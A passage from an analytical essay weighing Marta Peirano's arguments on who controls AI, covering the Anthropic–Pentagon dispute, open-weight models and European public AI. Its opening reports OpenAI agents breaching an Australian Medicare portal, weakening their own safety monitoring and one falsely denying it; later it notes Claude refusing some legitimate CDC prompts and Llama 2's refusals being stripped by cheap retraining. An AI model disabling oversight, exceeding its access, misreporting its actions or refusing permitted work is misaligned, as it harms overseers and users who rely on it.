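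OpenAI has published more cases since. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June one of the company's agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

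A company that wanted to advertise its power would be unlikely to leave a government uninformed for three months. The Australian portal also belongs to someone else, so OpenAI's word is not the only evidence of the breach. But a true warning can still be useful to OpenAI. The company chooses which internal cases to publish and how to describe them, and talk of a rogue machine can draw attention away from the people who gave it access.

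**The future as a distraction.** Nearly all of Peirano's examples are of present harm. She told Ramos, when discussing the Spanish schoolgirls, that a fake image degrades its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. On El hilo she described Elite, a Palantir application that draws heat maps showing where immigration agents can expect to find many people to deport, and said that the raids had also caught US citizens.

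In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether fears of catastrophe make people worry less about such concerns. They showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but no less about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiment measured opinions just after reading, so it can't show whether legislators with limited time neglect one problem for the other. In the Spanish case, a juvenile court in Badajoz gave fifteen minors a year's probation in 2024.

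Some long-term risks have also become present ones since Peirano spoke to Ramos. In 2023 an agent that switched off its own monitoring was hypothetical, but by October 2026 OpenAI had real cases to explain.

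## Who should control AI: companies, governments or public institutions

On El hilo in March 2026, Peirano repeated a favourite line of her own, that AI models are too important to leave to the "magnificent seven", the stock market's nickname for Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. She has also joked about one man with one firm building an atomic bomb and flying to Mars, to make a point about democracy as well as wealth. She argued that such projects once needed a state, but now one person can decide on them without winning an election or answering to a parliament.

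Peirano objects to the costly AI arms race and proposes instead that Europe and the rest of the world build an AI without a single centre, like the internet. In her view, AI began in universities and should stay there. She said the technology and knowledge already exist, but a generation of politicians equal to the task is missing.

### How large companies control AI

Peirano's list of seven is only a rough guide, because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the strongest families of models. In *Inteligencia artificial*, the economist Cecilia Rikap (2023) explains why the older giants still matter. They buy start-ups, and Google has bought more AI start-ups than any other company. They also invest in other firms. In 2019 Microsoft gave OpenAI $1 billion in return for exclusive access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's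 cloud for training. Less obviously, the giants publish some of their code, which outside programmers improve for free, and combine the result with code they keep secret.

Rikap wrote that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI. The stake fell to about 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI now buys computing power from several of Microsoft's rivals. A start-up can evidently become less dependent on a large technology company, but OpenAI did so by becoming one itself.

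Rikap's evidence complicates Peirano's proposal to return AI to the universities. One study Rikap cites traced more than 60,000 AI researchers and found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. In Rikap's own sample of conference papers, about 100 universities had at least one researcher who also worked for a large US technology company. The companies make the money from research they share with universities, so returning AI to the universities would not be enough to take it away from the companies. Peirano's history is also incomplete, since universities developed neural networks but Google developed the transformer.

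### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Peirano's main example was Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. She said the Biden administration had called the AI companies together in 2025 and Anthropic had won the contract. She merged two events. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under Biden, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the agreement, worth up to $200 million, was made in July 2025, six months after Biden left office. The correct date helps her argument, because the Trump administration awarded the contract when the restrictions it later attacked were already in force.

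Those restrictions banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The US government can buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

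Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said that the military wanted neither thing and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed less about current plans than about who sets the limits. The word "lawful" didn't settle the matter, because buying the records in Amodei's example is legal.

On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to Peirano, the government threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms, or to declare the company a danger to the supply chain, a label meant for firms tied to enemy states. She called this extortion, because Anthropic could not be both indispensable and too dangerous to work with. Amodei had made the same point a month earlier.

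The threats are less contradictory than they sound, because a supplier can be a risk when its customer can't do without it. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, told a podcast that he had been alarmed to realise how far the Pentagon depended on one supplier, with no alternative if a "guardrail" or refusal stopped the software during a fight (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Still, the proposed remedies were opposites, which suggests that Hegseth cared more about getting the clause accepted than about any particular danger in Claude.

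Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Peirano said on El hilo that the government had no legal power to forbid such business. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, agreed, and also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She considered it significant that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

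A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington, where the federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting saboteurs, and that a contractor that openly enforces its terms is not one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. The request was still pending in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

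Peirano was probably right that the military had used Claude in its operations, but she overstated how openly the government had said so. Axios relied on two unnamed sources for its report that Claude was used in the capture of Venezuela's president. The reports about Iran also relied on two unnamed sources, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), and the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model. Firmer evidence came after the interview, in a court order of 8 April, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which states that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024.

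### Whether companies share responsibility

Peirano concluded from the dispute that AI companies are jointly responsible for what governments do with their models and can't disclaim that responsibility after selling the technology. A government can buy a tank and take it wherever it likes, she said, but Claude, ChatGPT and Google's models are services that run on cloud infrastructure outside the state's possession. She argued that a government therefore can't use one to watch its citizens or kill people unless the company takes part.

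The Pentagon started from much the same premise and concluded that Anthropic was a threat. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted both him and Peirano, who had confused where a model runs with who controls it. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It can only train a replacement, which the department tests before using. Even the two bans are promises in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and it can't see directly whether the Pentagon keeps them.

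Anthropic can't interrupt an operation, but the appeals court found that it keeps some control over time. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

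On this view, much of Peirano's conclusion still holds, and it doesn't depend on her contrast with the tank. A company that sells tanks to a government it knows is shooting protesters shares the blame, even though it can't stop the engines remotely. Its responsibility depends on what it knew and whether it could have refused. Anthropic accepts a narrower role, saying that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

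The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, thinks that even this is too much. AFPI argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations, because people who answer to voters should set the terms of war. Peirano can't easily dismiss this, since she too objects to unelected people making decisions that should be left to states. On El hilo, she answered that some elected leaders are behaving undemocratically. She saw an opportunity, which she called improbable, for the technology companies to agree among themselves not to take part.

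That agreement would depend on the same few owners whose power she wants to reduce, and a single willing supplier could defeat it. Budasoff pointed out that OpenAI had immediately answered the Pentagon's call. Some of its employees disagreed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google staff filed in their personal capacities to support Anthropic. But Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

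### The boomerang argument

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and the company's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for that work and for offensive cyber operations. Peirano's "boomerang" argument, though she didn't direct it at Anthropic, implies that the ban won't keep protecting Americans. She says that governments which use tools to violate rights abroad always end up using them at home, on minorities first. She argues that using such tools changes people's values, so they find new victims when they have finished with the old ones.

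She pointed to Palantir, which began by building software to fight Islamist terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Its heat maps now guide immigration raids, which she said also catch US citizens. She also asked why Trump was building permanent detention centres when his plan should end once he had deported the 14 million people he had promised to remove.

Some historical cases support her. In the 1890s Edward Henry, a British police official in colonial Bengal, introduced a system for classifying fingerprints and brought it to Scotland Yard in 1901. The historian Alfred McCoy, in *Policing America's Empire* (2009), traces part of the surveillance of Americans during the First World War to methods the US Army developed in the Philippines. But "always" is too strong. The United States has killed thousands of people abroad with armed drones and has not used them that way at home. Looking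 only at the tools that came back makes the pattern seem universal. The argument works better as a warning about what can happen when courts and legislators don't intervene.

One of her examples is also uncertain. Peirano said "we know" that immigration agents use Palantir together with Claude, but she gave no source. The partnership that Palantir and Anthropic announced in 2024 was for defence and intelligence agencies. After Trump's order, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agency ICE, told its staff to block Anthropic's tools. Claude could still have been running inside a contractor's software, so the claim may be true.

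### Falling barriers and open models

Enrique Dans (2023), in *El futuro ecosistema de la IA*, doubted that AI would end up in a few hands. Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain, pointed out that competitors such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had appeared soon after OpenAI's image generator. He described the ingredients of AI as data, which almost anyone could gather, and statistics, which anyone could learn, though he phrased much of his argument as questions. But the EU was drafting its AI law, and he feared that compulsory licences would kill open-source development and leave the field to a few corporations.

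The law that the EU adopted in 2024 exempted open-source models from many of its duties, except for the most powerful models. Dans largely got what he asked for, but the strongest models still come from a handful of companies. In *No, esos no son los “arquitectos” de la inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2025) criticised *Time* magazine in December 2025 for celebrating unelected executives whose power people had come to treat as normal. He had already called such concentration of power dreadful in 2023, when he presented it as one of two possible futures. His values had not changed by 2025, but he now described it as already happening.

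He was right about part of the market. Companies publish the parameters of open-weight models, so others can run and adapt them on their own machines without sending their conversations to OpenAI. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. At the end of 2026 the strongest open models are Chinese and still only months behind. But using a good model has become much easier than making one, and users of open-weight models depend on a few companies continuing to publish them.

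Publishing powerful models also creates safety risks. A company can correct a closed model, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. The built-in protections of published models may also be easy to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Meta's Llama 2 so that it almost never refused harmful requests. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and suggested giving outside researchers controlled access instead.

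Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure how much danger open models add to what people can already do with closed models and search engines. They found too little evidence to measure this for most kinds of misuse. The added danger will change as models improve. A lag of a few months between closed and open models helps only if defenders use that time to fix the weaknesses that new models can exploit.

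Peirano welcomed the dispute with the Pentagon because it showed that a government needs the company's cooperation. Free software spreads power, but it also removes this check, which gave her some hope. A government can download an open-weight model and use it without anyone's cooperation. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on a Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use.

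### Whether Europe already has what it needs

The internet is an imperfect precedent for public AI. The US Defense Department paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, and universities did much of the work. The internet could then grow without a centre because each new network paid for its own machines and only had to follow shared rules. Training a large model, however, usually requires thousands of chips in one place, constantly exchanging results. In 2022, more than 1,000 researchers from many countries built the language model BLOOM. Their project is close to what Peirano wants, but they trained the model on a single French public supercomputer.

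Spain has public language models too. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center published ALIA-40B in January 2025, having trained it on its MareNostrum 5 machine. The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is six operations for each parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of word fragments it reads. ALIA-40B has 40 billion parameters and had read about seven trillion fragments:

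6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

By the same formula, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twenty times as many as ALIA. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about twice ALIA's computation for its V3 model, which came close to the best closed models of the time, while ALIA did not. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips for the final run, fewer than half the number in MareNostrum 5. That figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and MareNostrum 5 also has to serve many other scientists. Even so, the difference between the two models owed a good deal to skill, data and priorities, which supports Peirano's view that the obstacle is not purely technical.

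The leading companies have since built far larger sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so Colossus 2 is a good example of the personal power that worries Peirano. China has plenty of energy and a government determined to catch up, but Huawei can't make enough good chips. Europe would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, so political will alone would not free it from American companies.

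The EU plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, at a total cost of about €30 billion, which is less than OpenAI's current annual revenue. Xinhua, reporting on a meeting of EU leaders in November 2026, quoted Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Peirano's claim that we already have all the infrastructure we need is therefore wrong if the aim is to match the strongest models.

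She could answer that she rejects that race. A public model some months behind the best would be good enough for translation, teaching and most office work, and European universities could start from an open-weight model today. This would make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it wouldn't reduce the surveillance she described on El hilo, because the US government would keep using American models whatever Spain built. Public ownership could even make surveillance easier in Europe, since a ministry that owned both the records and the model wouldn't have to ask a company for access. This is a good reason to prefer universities, as Peirano does, provided that the governments funding them can't dictate how they use the models.
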